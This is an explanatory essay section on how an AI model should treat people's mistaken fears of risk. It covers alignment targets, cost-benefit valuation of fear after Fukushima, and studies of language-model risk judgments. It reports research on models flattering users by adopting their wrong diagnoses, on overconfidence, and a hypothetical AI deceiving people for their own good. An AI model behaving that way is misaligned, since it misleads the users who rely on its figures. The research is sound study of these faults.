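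The first major problem is that the procedure may not produce a single answer. People who learned reactor physics before meeting any evacuees might settle on different values from people who met evacuees first. The programmers also have to choose the initial extrapolation rules. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could use these to work out what rules people would prefer, but he admitted that different starting points might lead to different final rules, each best by its own standard. He was willing to accept that, as long as the world turned out to be a good place to live.

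He did suggest that if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. He also suggested that it should need much more agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one. This second rule is sensible for drastic and irreversible actions, but it offers little guidance for the state that needs electricity, because stopping the reactor means building the gas plant.

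Checking the result is just as difficult. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he pointed out that Americans in 1800 would have recoiled from much of what Americans in 2000 considered progress, such as interracial marriage. If the AI predicted that a wiser humanity would feel no special horror at nuclear disasters, the judge couldn't tell whether people had outgrown a prejudice or the AI had made a mistake. Letting the judge veto anything shocking would block moral progress, but without that power the judge couldn't guard against such mistakes.

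Yudkowsky did not recommend that people treat each other this way. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, since humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering with others "for their own good". He thought a wish-granting superintelligence needed different precautions, because a single mistaken wish could be fatal. An AI that helps the teacher write a letter to the energy commission seems closer to the friend than to the superintelligence. It can give her the figures, listen to her reasons and leave her preference as it is.

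### Gabriel's six targets

Idealized preferences are only one of the things an AI might follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sets out six, and the teacher's case shows how far apart they can be:

| Target | What the AI follows | In the teacher's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she literally tells it to do | Write "stop the reactor" on a leaflet |
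| Expressed intentions | What she means by it | Write a leaflet likely to stop the reactor |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Infer from her home beside a busy road that she hardly minds dirty air |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Correct her figures, then help with whatever she still wants |
| Interests or well-being | What is objectively good for her | Support the reactor if the gas plant is worse for her health |
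| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | Weigh her dread against the claims of the 20 people who would die |

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, thinks revealed preferences are a poor guide, although economists have long studied them and an AI can observe behaviour without interrupting anyone. It is hard to infer what people want from what they do, and behaviour reveals preferences only about choices people face. Emergencies are rare, and hardly anyone has chosen between power stations or decided whether to risk a meltdown, so an AI would have little behaviour to learn from.

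Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour wouldn't show that an AI ought to act on the preferences it reveals. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or impatience. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. And people adapt to bad conditions. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had hard lives may accept deprivation more easily than those raised in comfort. A town that has breathed factory fumes for generations may never complain about a new factory, and an AI that followed the town's behaviour would keep directing pollution there.

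Informed preferences would avoid many of these errors but not all. Gabriel, following David Hume, points out that a perfectly informed and logical person could still want to hurt themselves or others. Some philosophers reply that rationality also rules out worthless goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they don't agree on which goals are worthless. An AI that called the teacher's dread irrational in this stronger sense would be taking a side in that dispute.

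Gabriel therefore favours moral principles that give people some freedom to direct the AI but limit what it may do. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can all endorse on reflection, by a process they consider fair, rather than to find the one true morality and program it in. For the power station, this means finding a rule that both the teacher and an asthmatic living downwind of the gas plant could accept. A rule would be hard to justify to the teacher if it ignored catastrophes, or to the asthmatic if it let dread outweigh any number of ordinary deaths.

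### Negotiated roles or a fixed floor

Two more recent proposals also give up trying to find out what people would ideally want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI should not be aligned with preferences, because people build their preferences out of reasons and values that a ranking leaves out, and because those preferences change from one situation to the next. They think an AI should instead meet standards suited to its social role, much as we expect different things of a nurse and a judge, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. There would be many AI systems with different duties, and none would have to represent the will of humanity.

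Under this proposal, how an AI treats dread that remains after correction would depend on its role. People might agree that a personal assistant should tell the teacher the real odds and still help her campaign against the reactor. They might also agree that an AI advising the state energy commission should report expected deaths and public dread separately, so that officials can't confuse the two. Neither system would need to predict what the teacher would think after a thousand years of reflection.

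The agreement could still contain the mistakes that made correction necessary. If most negotiators believed that reactors can explode like atomic bombs, they might write a standard that gives nuclear risks ten times the weight of any other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that accuracy is part of being a good assistant, and most people would probably agree to that. But then the standard has to settle some matters before the negotiation begins.

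Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, start from the observation that billions of people hold values that no major AI company would want its systems to promote. According to UNICEF figures they cite, about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment. They worry that people with such values would simply endorse them when negotiating with one another. So they propose minimum requirements that no preference can override: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

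Competence, which means solving the user's problem, is the goal, and the other three parts limit how the AI may pursue it. For example, an AI may help write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a satisfied customer. Likewise, it could write the teacher the strongest honest leaflet against the reactor but could not state that 100,000 people will die. When no course of action satisfies every limit, the AI should refuse.

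Honesty also limits how an AI may try to help people. A system rewarded only for results would learn that lies can be useful, because patients who are overconfident in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it. Similarly, it might tell the teacher that the reactor carries no risk, since a calmer public would choose the plant that kills fewer people. Kazeev and Phan rule out such deception however many lives it would save. They contrast their floor with Yudkowsky's scheme on this point, because an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated wishes would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity approved.

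They admit that critics can call the floor a product of Western thought. They reply that each part can be tested against something other than public opinion, such as reality for accuracy and what the system itself represents as true for honesty. This is most convincing for accuracy, since the number of people who die from a gas plant's fumes doesn't depend on anyone's culture. Their floor is less rigid than the word "non-negotiable" suggests. They accept that a commercial assistant can only be somewhat more honest than the society around it, because customers would abandon one that refused all help with sales talk. And where a law requires an AI to leave something out, they would have it comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission if it can.

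Kazeev and Phan leave many value trade-offs above the floor open, including the one between economic growth and conservation. A trade-off is open if no outside test shows that one side is right and neither side requires the AI to breach the floor. The teacher's final position meets both conditions. No measurement can establish how many scattered deaths are as bad as one disaster, and an AI can help her without lying or breaking the law. It should therefore correct her figures without trying to change her dread.

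That settles what the AI owes her as a user, but not whether the energy commission should build the reactor. Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal determines what counts as a competent answer, and a commission that serves five million people has no single goal of that kind. Some of those people share the teacher's dread, and about 20 people will die if the commission acts on it.

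## Should mistaken fear count as a harm?

The teacher kept her dread after accepting the figures, but many frightened people never accept them. These people lie awake and spend money on protection whether or not the danger exists. An official or an AI that decides not to act on the public's factual errors must still decide whether to ignore the suffering those errors cause.

### Happyville

Portney (1992) isolates this problem with an imaginary town in *Trouble in Happyville*. You are the town's director of environmental protection. A natural substance has got into the drinking water, and all 1,000 adults believe it may explain their high cancer rate. Each is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The world's ten best risk assessors, including several who work for an anti-cancer campaign group, find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. You have explained this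 repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still terrified.

The economist Portney asked readers of a policy journal what the annual benefit of cleaning the water was. Measured the usual way, by willingness to pay, the benefit is $1 million. But if the assessors are right, the treatment would prevent no cancers, which suggests the benefit is zero. Another economist, Robert Pollak, used the phrase "imagined risks" in the title of a 1998 article on cost-benefit analysis, and Happyville's risk is a pure example. Real disputes usually involve a danger that exists but is smaller than people think.

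Portney then changed the story so that a company had polluted the water and the town was suing. Would someone who valued the cleanup's benefit at $1 million also make the company pay $1 million in damages for a substance that hurts nobody? It is consistent to say no, because a cleanup could make the residents better off even if the company doesn't owe them the full $1 million for their fear. The company might owe them something for putting a chemical in their water without asking, but that wrong would be the same if nobody had panicked. Still, the lawsuit makes it more obvious that someone has to pay when a government assigns a dollar value to fear.

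### Two directors and a bottle of water

In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) compared two well-meaning directors. The populist tries to maximize the residents' welfare as it would be if their beliefs were true, so he may clean the water. The paternalist relies on his own beliefs about the danger. They showed that he might clean the water too, even if he believes it is safe, because he has to consider how the residents respond to what he does.

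Suppose a larger town has 10,000 residents, and each would pay $100 a year for a cleanup that costs $600,000 a year. The water is harmless, but each resident spends $80 a year on bottled water to avoid it. The result depends on what the director counts:

| What the director counts | Yearly benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| What residents would pay | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Cancers prevented | $0 | −$600,000 |
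| Needless bottled water avoided | $800,000 | $200,000 |

A paternalist who is sure the water is safe won't clean it if cancer is the only harm he counts, but he will if he also counts what residents spend on bottled water. He uses their belief that the water is dangerous to predict what they will buy, not as evidence about the water.

He could instead spend $200,000 a year on an information campaign. If it persuades a share $s$ of the residents to drink from the tap, it does better than the cleanup when

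$$\$800{,}000 \times s - \$200{,}000 > \$200{,}000, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The campaign has to persuade more than half the town. In Portney's version it would fail, since skilful explanation has already persuaded nobody.

But the cleanup, like the campaign, can fail if people distrust officials. The town saves the full $800,000 only if everyone stops buying bottled water once the treatment plant opens. If fewer than three quarters of buyers stop, the town saves less than the $600,000 it spends. People who don't believe officials about the test results may not believe them about the treatment plant either.

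A partly successful campaign creates a further difficulty. Once a quarter of the residents trust the tap water, the other 7,500 spend $600,000 a year on bottled water, exactly the cost of the cleanup. If any more residents are persuaded, the paternalist no longer has a reason to clean the water for the rest. The populist would still favour a cleanup until 40 percent trusted the water.

*Valuing Environmental Quality Changes Using Averting Expenditures* (1990) examined a community in south-eastern Pennsylvania with contaminated groundwater. How much households spent to protect themselves varied with how risky they thought the contaminant was, whether they knew about it and whether they had young children. This supports the idea that perceived risk drives spending, but it doesn't show that the spending was wasted, because the contamination was real.

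The example also leaves out any other benefit of bottled water. If half the buyers would buy it anyway for the taste, the needless spending falls to $400,000 and the paternalist would again leave the water alone.

### Real risk, perceived risk and well-being

Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, gives a more general account in which people's well-being depends on both the real risk and the risk they perceive. In simplified form, a hazard's total cost to a person is

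$$\text{cost} = p \times D + F(q) + C(q)$$

Here $p$ is the real probability of harm, $D$ is how bad the harm would be, and $q$ is the probability the person believes. $F(q)$ is the distress that belief causes, and $C(q)$ is the loss from whatever the person does because of it. In Happyville $p$ is zero, so the whole loss comes from $F$ and $C$. For a family that has never thought about the radon in its basement, $F$ and $C$ are zero, so the whole loss comes from $p \times D$.

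In an earlier version, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, Johansson-Stenman assumed that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, and acknowledged that this is sometimes paternalistic. An official who follows this approach will protect a family from radon even if it never asks, and may also pay to relieve a fear he knows is groundless.

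The framework covers taxes and information as well as cleanups. If people underrate the harm that junk food does to them, a tax can bring their purchases closer to what they would buy if they knew the actual harm. The same reasoning supports a subsidy for something safe that people needlessly avoid, such as tap water. Information can reduce the error directly, but it costs money, so past some point providing more isn't worth the expense.

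Information can also increase fear. A radon warning gives the family a reason to test and ventilate the basement, which lowers $p$, but they may sleep badly until the work is done. The reduction in risk is usually worth some lost sleep. If only well-being matters, telling someone about a small risk they can do nothing about is harder to defend. Someone who thinks people have a right to know would tell them anyway, but the equation has no term for that right.

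### What is a day of fear worth?

An agency needs a monetary value for $F(q)$ to use it in a cost-benefit analysis. Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, proposes treating fear the way agencies already treat minor symptoms such as headaches and coughs. The analyst would predict how many days of fear a regulation would prevent and multiply that by a standard price per day. The price would come from surveys of what people would pay to avoid a day of fear.

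If each of the 10,000 residents has two frightened days a year and each day is valued at $10, ending the fear is worth $200,000. Adding the $800,000 spent on bottled water brings the cleanup's benefit to $1 million, which is also what the residents said they would pay. The two figures match partly because bottled water already protects residents from the cancer they imagine, so a cleanup mainly saves them the money they spend on bottles and gives them some peace of mind. When people can't protect themselves, the populist's figure also includes the value of preventing imaginary cancers, and the two methods can produce very different results.

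An analyst therefore shouldn't add the $200,000 to the $1 million, because willingness to pay already includes relief from fear. Adler's method also has an advantage over asking people what they would pay to remove the hazard. Their answer would depend on how likely they think cancer is, whereas they can put a price on a day of fear because they know from experience how unpleasant it is, even if they are completely wrong about the water.

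Putting a dollar value on fear can justify a choice that looks irrational. Suppose an anxious traveller wants to drive 600 miles to see a sister instead of flying. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the drive carries a risk of death of about 7 in a million. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, that risk costs about $70, and the risk of the flight is tiny by comparison. A traveller who would pay $150 to avoid two hours of terror in the air is right to drive if the extra time and fuel cost less than $80. In that case, an AI agent that booked the flight because the traveller had misjudged the odds would make the traveller worse off.

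### Three objections

If governments pay to relieve fear, people have a reason to spread it. Suppose the director promises to clean the water whenever needless spending on bottled water exceeds the $600,000 cost. A company that builds treatment plants would then have a motive to frighten the residents until they spend more than $60 each. The policy would reward Kuran and Sunstein's availability entrepreneurs. An AI that ranked hazards by how alarmed the public comments sounded would give campaigners the same incentive.

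Counting what people do as well as what they say removes some of this incentive, because writing an angry letter is easy but buying bottled water for a year is expensive. It also helps if the people who want a cleanup pay for it themselves, as Happyville's residents offer to, since they then gain nothing by exaggerating. Neither rule would stop the treatment company, because the fear it creates is sincere, but the director can hire a different company and prosecute false advertising. The objection remains a good reason not to promise in advance to respond to fear, but it is a weaker reason to abandon people who are already frightened through no fault of their own.

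A measure meant to reassure people may convince them that they were right to worry. Residents who see the town spend $600,000 on its water could reasonably conclude that something was wrong with it. Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz found in 2005 that telling people about precautions against mobile phone radiation tended to make them more worried. The worry can also spread to people whom the cleanup doesn't help. In the example, the whole $200,000 gain disappears if 2,500 people in the next town hear about the cleanup and start buying bottled water.

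Reassuring measures can also fail because they are inconvenient. After September 2001, stricter airport security might have saved lives even without stopping any terrorists, if it had persuaded nervous travellers to fly instead of drive. But Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated in 2007 that the new baggage screening cut passenger numbers by about 6 percent, so it may have put more people on the roads. The paternalist's case for reassurance depends on a prediction about behaviour, which he should test before spending the money.

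The most troubling objection is that money spent on comfort might have saved lives elsewhere. If the $600,000 comes from a fixed safety budget, it could have paid for safer gas heaters, for example. The objection is weaker when residents pay for the cleanup with money they would otherwise spend on bottled water, since the cleanup then leaves them with more to spend on everything else. It is much stronger when comforting one group leads to deaths in another.

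The teacher's energy commission faces that choice. At $10 million per life, the 20 deaths from the gas plant count as $200 million. At $10 per frightened day, 20 million such days would count as the same amount. The reactor would cause that many over 40 years if each of the five million people the commission serves were frightened for one day a decade. By this arithmetic, mild but widespread unease could justify building the gas plant even though it kills more people.

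Those who favor assigning fear a value can reply that agencies already add up headaches in this way, and that nearly everyone accepts some tiny risk of death for comfort. That reply works best when each person trades their own comfort against their own risk. The asthmatic who lives downwind of the gas plant breathes much of the smoke but gets almost none of the relief. A commission could count fear when it compares options that are about equally deadly, but refuse to let it outweigh a clear difference in deaths. It would then sometimes accept a great deal of severe distress to save one life, which is also hard to defend. The arithmetic at least shows how much the result depends on the value assigned to a day of fear, which the commission should publish separately from the total.

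### What the closures after Fukushima cost

Germany made a choice much like the commission's. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany then had 17 reactors, which produced roughly a quarter of its electricity. About 250,000 people protested against nuclear power in the following weeks. The government had recently extended the reactors' working lives, but it took eight of them offline and soon decided to close the rest by 2022.

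Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of closing the country's nuclear reactors. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict how much each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The cost came to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

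People usually quote higher figures. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its number from a draft that put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. The published total is much lower, so 1,100 may be too high.

Neither the draft nor the published summary lists relief from fear among the benefits of closing reactors. Germany has a little over 80 million people, so the closures cost roughly €37 to €100 per person per year. If avoiding a day of fear is worth €10, the closures would have had to spare every resident about four to ten days of fear a year to be worth the cost. Jan Goebel and colleagues found in 2015 that Germans became more worried about the environment after the accident, and that the change of policy helped to calm them, especially those who lived near the oldest reactors, so giving way to the fear seems to have reduced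 it in this case. But they found no significant fall in Germans' overall satisfaction with life after the accident, which makes it hard to believe that the average German was losing a week a year to fear of reactors.

In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that they may not have known its costs and benefits. People can easily picture a reactor accident, but they can't trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular coal plant. The 81 percent also includes people who object to leaving nuclear waste to later generations, and better figures on air pollution might not change their minds.

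Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and replaced them mainly with fossil fuels, which raised the price of electricity. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* that the higher prices led people to use less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. In a 2020 summary, Neidell and colleagues calculated that, if the effect was the same across the whole country, the higher prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did. They put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation.

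That comparison, though striking, isn't enough to judge whether the shutdown was a mistake, because one would also need to know how many people future accidents would have killed if the reactors had stayed open. The fear also had some basis, since Fukushima had just shown that a tsunami could overwhelm a Japanese plant's defences.

Some of the deaths came from the government's response to the shortage, which was to set targets for saving electricity and urge people to meet them. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different targets and found that the campaigns raised mortality, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. Higher prices accounted for less than half of the electricity saved. Officials could have closed the same reactors and told elderly people to leave the air conditioning on.

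A government can also relieve fear of nuclear power more cheaply than by closing reactors. For example, it could set up a citizens' board with the power to shut a plant down, like the one in Slovic's study of trust. An AI advising the teacher's commission could estimate how much of the public's fear such a board would relieve, and what it would cost, before recommending a gas plant that would kill 20 people.

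## Are an AI's own risk judgments reliable enough to correct people?

The examples so far took as given that the town's water was harmless and that the gas plant would kill 20 people. An AI that corrects real people has to find the right figures itself. Most AI assistants are language models trained on huge amounts of human-written text, so they may have learned the public's mistakes along with the official statistics.

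Such a system could mislead the teacher about the reactor in four ways. Its estimate of the danger might be wrong. It might be far too confident in a reasonable estimate. It might word a good estimate in a way that she misunderstands. Or its answer might lean towards what she wants to hear, or what suits the company that built the system.

### Do vivid dangers mislead models too?

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compared American deaths in 2023 with news coverage and found a mismatch, as the Oregon researchers had in 1978. A model that learned from the news might overestimate how common dramatic deaths are, but it has probably also learned from mortality tables. The most direct test would be to ask a current model how often each of the 41 causes of death in the 1978 study occurs and compare its answers with official figures. Nobody seems to have published such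 a test, so the evidence comes from more artificial tests.

*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives a medical example of what availability bias would look like in a model. A young woman has a breast lump that moves when pressed. Medical writing mentions breast cancer so often that a model might choose that diagnosis, although a fibroadenoma, which is benign, is far more common at her age.

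Availability seems to be one of the models' weaker biases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on pairs of management decisions that differed only in a detail known to bias people. On a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, GPT-4o scored 0.13 for availability and 0.60 for anchoring, which means being swayed by an irrelevant number. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) measured resistance to bias, with 1 as the best score. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 0.89 to 0.96 on availability, but only 0.40 to 0.55 on representativeness, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype.

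*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists had designed for people. Advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally, but their answers to questions about preferences became more like people's as the models improved. This is encouraging for an AI that only corrects facts, although models may do well on famous experiments partly because those experiments were in their training data.

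AI models also handle probabilities better than most people do. A common mistake is to rate two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with people on this and related errors. GPT-5 made this mistake in 18.8 percent of its judgments and people in 58.5 percent, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026).

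Jhang tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on problems that people often get wrong because they ignore how rare something is. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%$$

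Models solved such problems almost perfectly when Jhang had them write out the arithmetic in short steps. Other prompts made models less accurate. When Jhang asked for several guesses at once, the average error was 2.75 percentage points larger if the model also had to give each guess a weight.

Telling a model to avoid bias doesn't work reliably either. Bini and colleagues found that asking models to be rational reduced their biases, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that warnings about bias lowered accuracy by 4.4 percent on questions about probability and decisions. They tested three older models, whose answers to these questions shifted by about 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale when the question contained something irrelevant. The benchmark's test for the category that includes availability measures whether a model's choice depends on which option comes first,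 so it can't show whether models overrate vivid dangers.

### A model's view of danger and its appetite for risk

An assistant may advise against a skiing holiday because it thinks skiing is dangerous, or just because it is cautious. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models expressed far more concern than people about health and moral risks. They were also very reluctant to take recreational risks such as extreme sports, even though they often rated those risks as less serious than people did.

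Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated the two by recording how dangerous a model thought a situation was, and then what it did at each level of perceived danger. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and investing money in an unstable market. In each task, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels from most cautious to most aggressive. They then calculated a score for risk attitude:

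$$\text{risk attitude} = \int_0^1 E(x)\,dx$$

Here $x$ is the danger rating divided by 100, and $E(x)$ is the average decision level at that rating. If two models rate a storm at 60 but only one keeps flying, that one scores higher.

Most models were consistent within a task. At similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same level of caution 99.7 percent of the time and Grok 4 did so 80 percent. But Qwen3-Max's danger ratings varied widely across repeats of identical drone conditions.

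Five of the six models also kept the same order from task to task, so a model that was bolder than another with the drone was also bolder with patients and money. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest of the six with the drone but the most cautious in the other two tasks. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking was only weakly related to the other rankings, and the relationship could easily have been due to chance. The study therefore shows that some models have a stable attitude to risk, but a developer would need to test a new model to find out whether it has one.

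The drone results are also harder to interpret because the models rated the danger after flying. A model that flew recklessly and hit a wall might have rated the conditions as more dangerous for that reason. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that how much risk a model will take depends on the scenario in which a gamble is presented as well as on the odds.

Sun, Min and colleagues found that the models' attitudes to risk fell within a much narrower range than people's. Six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people anyway, but the result points to a danger. If millions of users take advice from a few similar models, bold and cautious users may all get recommendations that suit someone in the middle. An assistant can avoid this by giving the odds separately from its advice and basing the advice on how much risk the user is willing to take.

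### How sure should a model be?

If a model claims 90 percent confidence in each of 100 answers, about 90 of them should be right. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models on reasoning questions whose answers they were unlikely to have seen in training. The models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 percentage points (GPT-3.5). People got 66 percent right and thought they had got 70 percent.

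Developers have since replaced all five models, so those figures don't describe current ones. The study's findings about how people react to a model's answers are more likely to still apply. Seeing a model's answer made people 6 to 7 points more accurate, but it raised their confidence by even more. Their overconfidence doubled when they saw only the answer and nearly tripled when they also saw how sure the model was. These effects came from people who were unsure at first, while those who were already confident barely changed. An AI that corrects beliefs about risk may therefore make hesitant users too certain and have little effect on those who are confidently wrong.

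Judging risk reliably includes knowing when not to answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested models with scoring that gave nothing for a right answer and took away a point for a wrong one, so the best strategy was never to answer. The models declined only 6 to 42 percent of the time, even though the scoring was explained in their instructions. A user who asks about a new chemical whose risks are unknown would be better off hearing that than getting a fluent guess.

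### What does "rare" mean?

European guidance gives drug makers precise definitions for the words they use to describe side effects. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what such words mean and compared their answers with the guidance and with earlier studies of how people read them:

| Word | European guidance | People's average reading | Chatbots' average reading |
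|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% |

Someone who asks a chatbot how likely a "rare" side effect is could get a figure more than 40 times too high. The chatbots mostly made the same mistake as the public, so they were poorly suited to correct it.

The chatbots also gave numbers less often when a question sounded anxious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no number for 31 percent of all questions but for 43 percent of anxious ones. ChatGPT-4o hardly ever gave a number. Anxious patients got longer and slightly more readable answers, but they may be the ones who most need a figure. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reviews an experiment in which patients taking statins estimated, on average, a 34 percent chance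 of a "common" side effect. When they saw the equivalent number instead, their average estimate was 8 percent.

Newer models still differ from people in how they use some probability words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 expressions into percentages. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But they put "possible" at about 51 percent, compared with 37 percent for people, and most also gave higher figures than people for "unlikely". If a model calls an accident "unlikely", an average reader may think the chance is lower than the model's own figure.

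Models also make mistakes in the reverse task, turning numbers into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models the output of an imaginary forecasting system and asked them to choose one phrase for how likely an event was and another for how certain the forecast was. The forecasts covered floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling and restaurants. The models usually gave the same answer to the same question, but they sometimes chose a weaker phrase for a higher probability. They were much worse at describing certainty. Giving them the statistics already worked out didn't solve the problem, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words.

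This test was somewhat harsh on the models. It penalized them for not using phrases such as "completely uncertain", although even the least certain forecasts were typically within about 7 percentage points of the central figure. Most of the nine models were also small. Still, an assistant can avoid most of these problems by telling the teacher that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 and giving the range the evidence allows.

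### Pleasing the user

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This can produce sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user who is wrong. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* compared ordinary simulated consultations with ones in which the patient arrived with a mistaken diagnosis. The mistaken diagnoses lowered the accuracy of six models, by as little as 7 points for the best model and as much as 39 points for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo.

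The models' wrong answers also matched the patient's own diagnosis 47 to 81 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. These were older models, and the stronger ones resisted better, but any amount of sycophancy is a serious fault in an AI meant to correct people. A parent who asks whether a preservative is safe should get the same estimate as one who writes that it obviously causes cancer. Developers can test for this by asking the same question with opposite opinions attached.

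### When a developer's choices distort the odds

A developer can also bias a model's judgments while trying to do something good. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested this with a guessing game. In one version, a red urn might hold 70 percent red chips and a blue urn 30 percent. Someone draws a chip from one of the urns and reports its colour, and the model has to judge which urn it came from. The person tells the truth 80 percent of the time, although the model doesn't know this. If both urns are equally likely at the start, a report of "red" should raise the probability of the red urn to

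$$\frac{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}{(0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2)+(0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2)} = 62\%$$

The researchers ran 6,600 sessions with models from OpenAI and Anthropic and changed only the description of the person making the report. A model that ignores the report leaves its estimate at 50 percent. The models did this in 13 percent of sessions when the person wasn't described, 17 percent when the person was a white schoolboy, and 77 percent when the person was a Black schoolboy. They often explained that they weren't using the person's race, but they had also disregarded the evidence in the report.

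When the models did use a report, they trusted Black people slightly more than white people, so a check of average trust could miss the problem. A warning that reports are sometimes wrong roughly doubled how often the models ignored them. Telling the models after each of 12 rounds whether the report had been true worked better, nearly eliminating the gap in trust between Black and white people with identical records in four of the five setups tested.

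Arnold and colleagues attribute the problem to training against discrimination. They tested finished models and didn't compare them before and after that training, so the cause is less certain than the effect. Whatever the cause, a state AI that reads 40,000 comments about pollution could make the same error. If it ignored a report of fumes because the writer mentioned being Black, it would lose information about the neighbourhood, and its ranking of hazards would be wrong but look impartial.

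### A 10 percent chance of catastrophe

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The question came word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, who disagreed far more than the models did:

| | Median | Mean | Middle 90 percent of answers |
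|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

Agreement among these 241 models is weaker evidence than agreement among forecasters who had each studied the question separately. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

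Statisticians can calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is $\rho$, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between the 241 models' errors is 0.5, together they provide about as much information as two independent forecasters, or about ten if it is 0.1. The real correlation is unknown because nobody knows the true risk, but it is probably high. Like the 20 neighbours who signed a petition about fumes because of one child's rash, the models probably base their judgments on much of the same evidence.

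Agreement between AI models can be informative even when they learned from the same sources. Models consistently rank heart disease above tornadoes as a cause of death in the United States, and the text they learned this from is based on death certificates. But published estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are based on people's opinions about something that has never happened.

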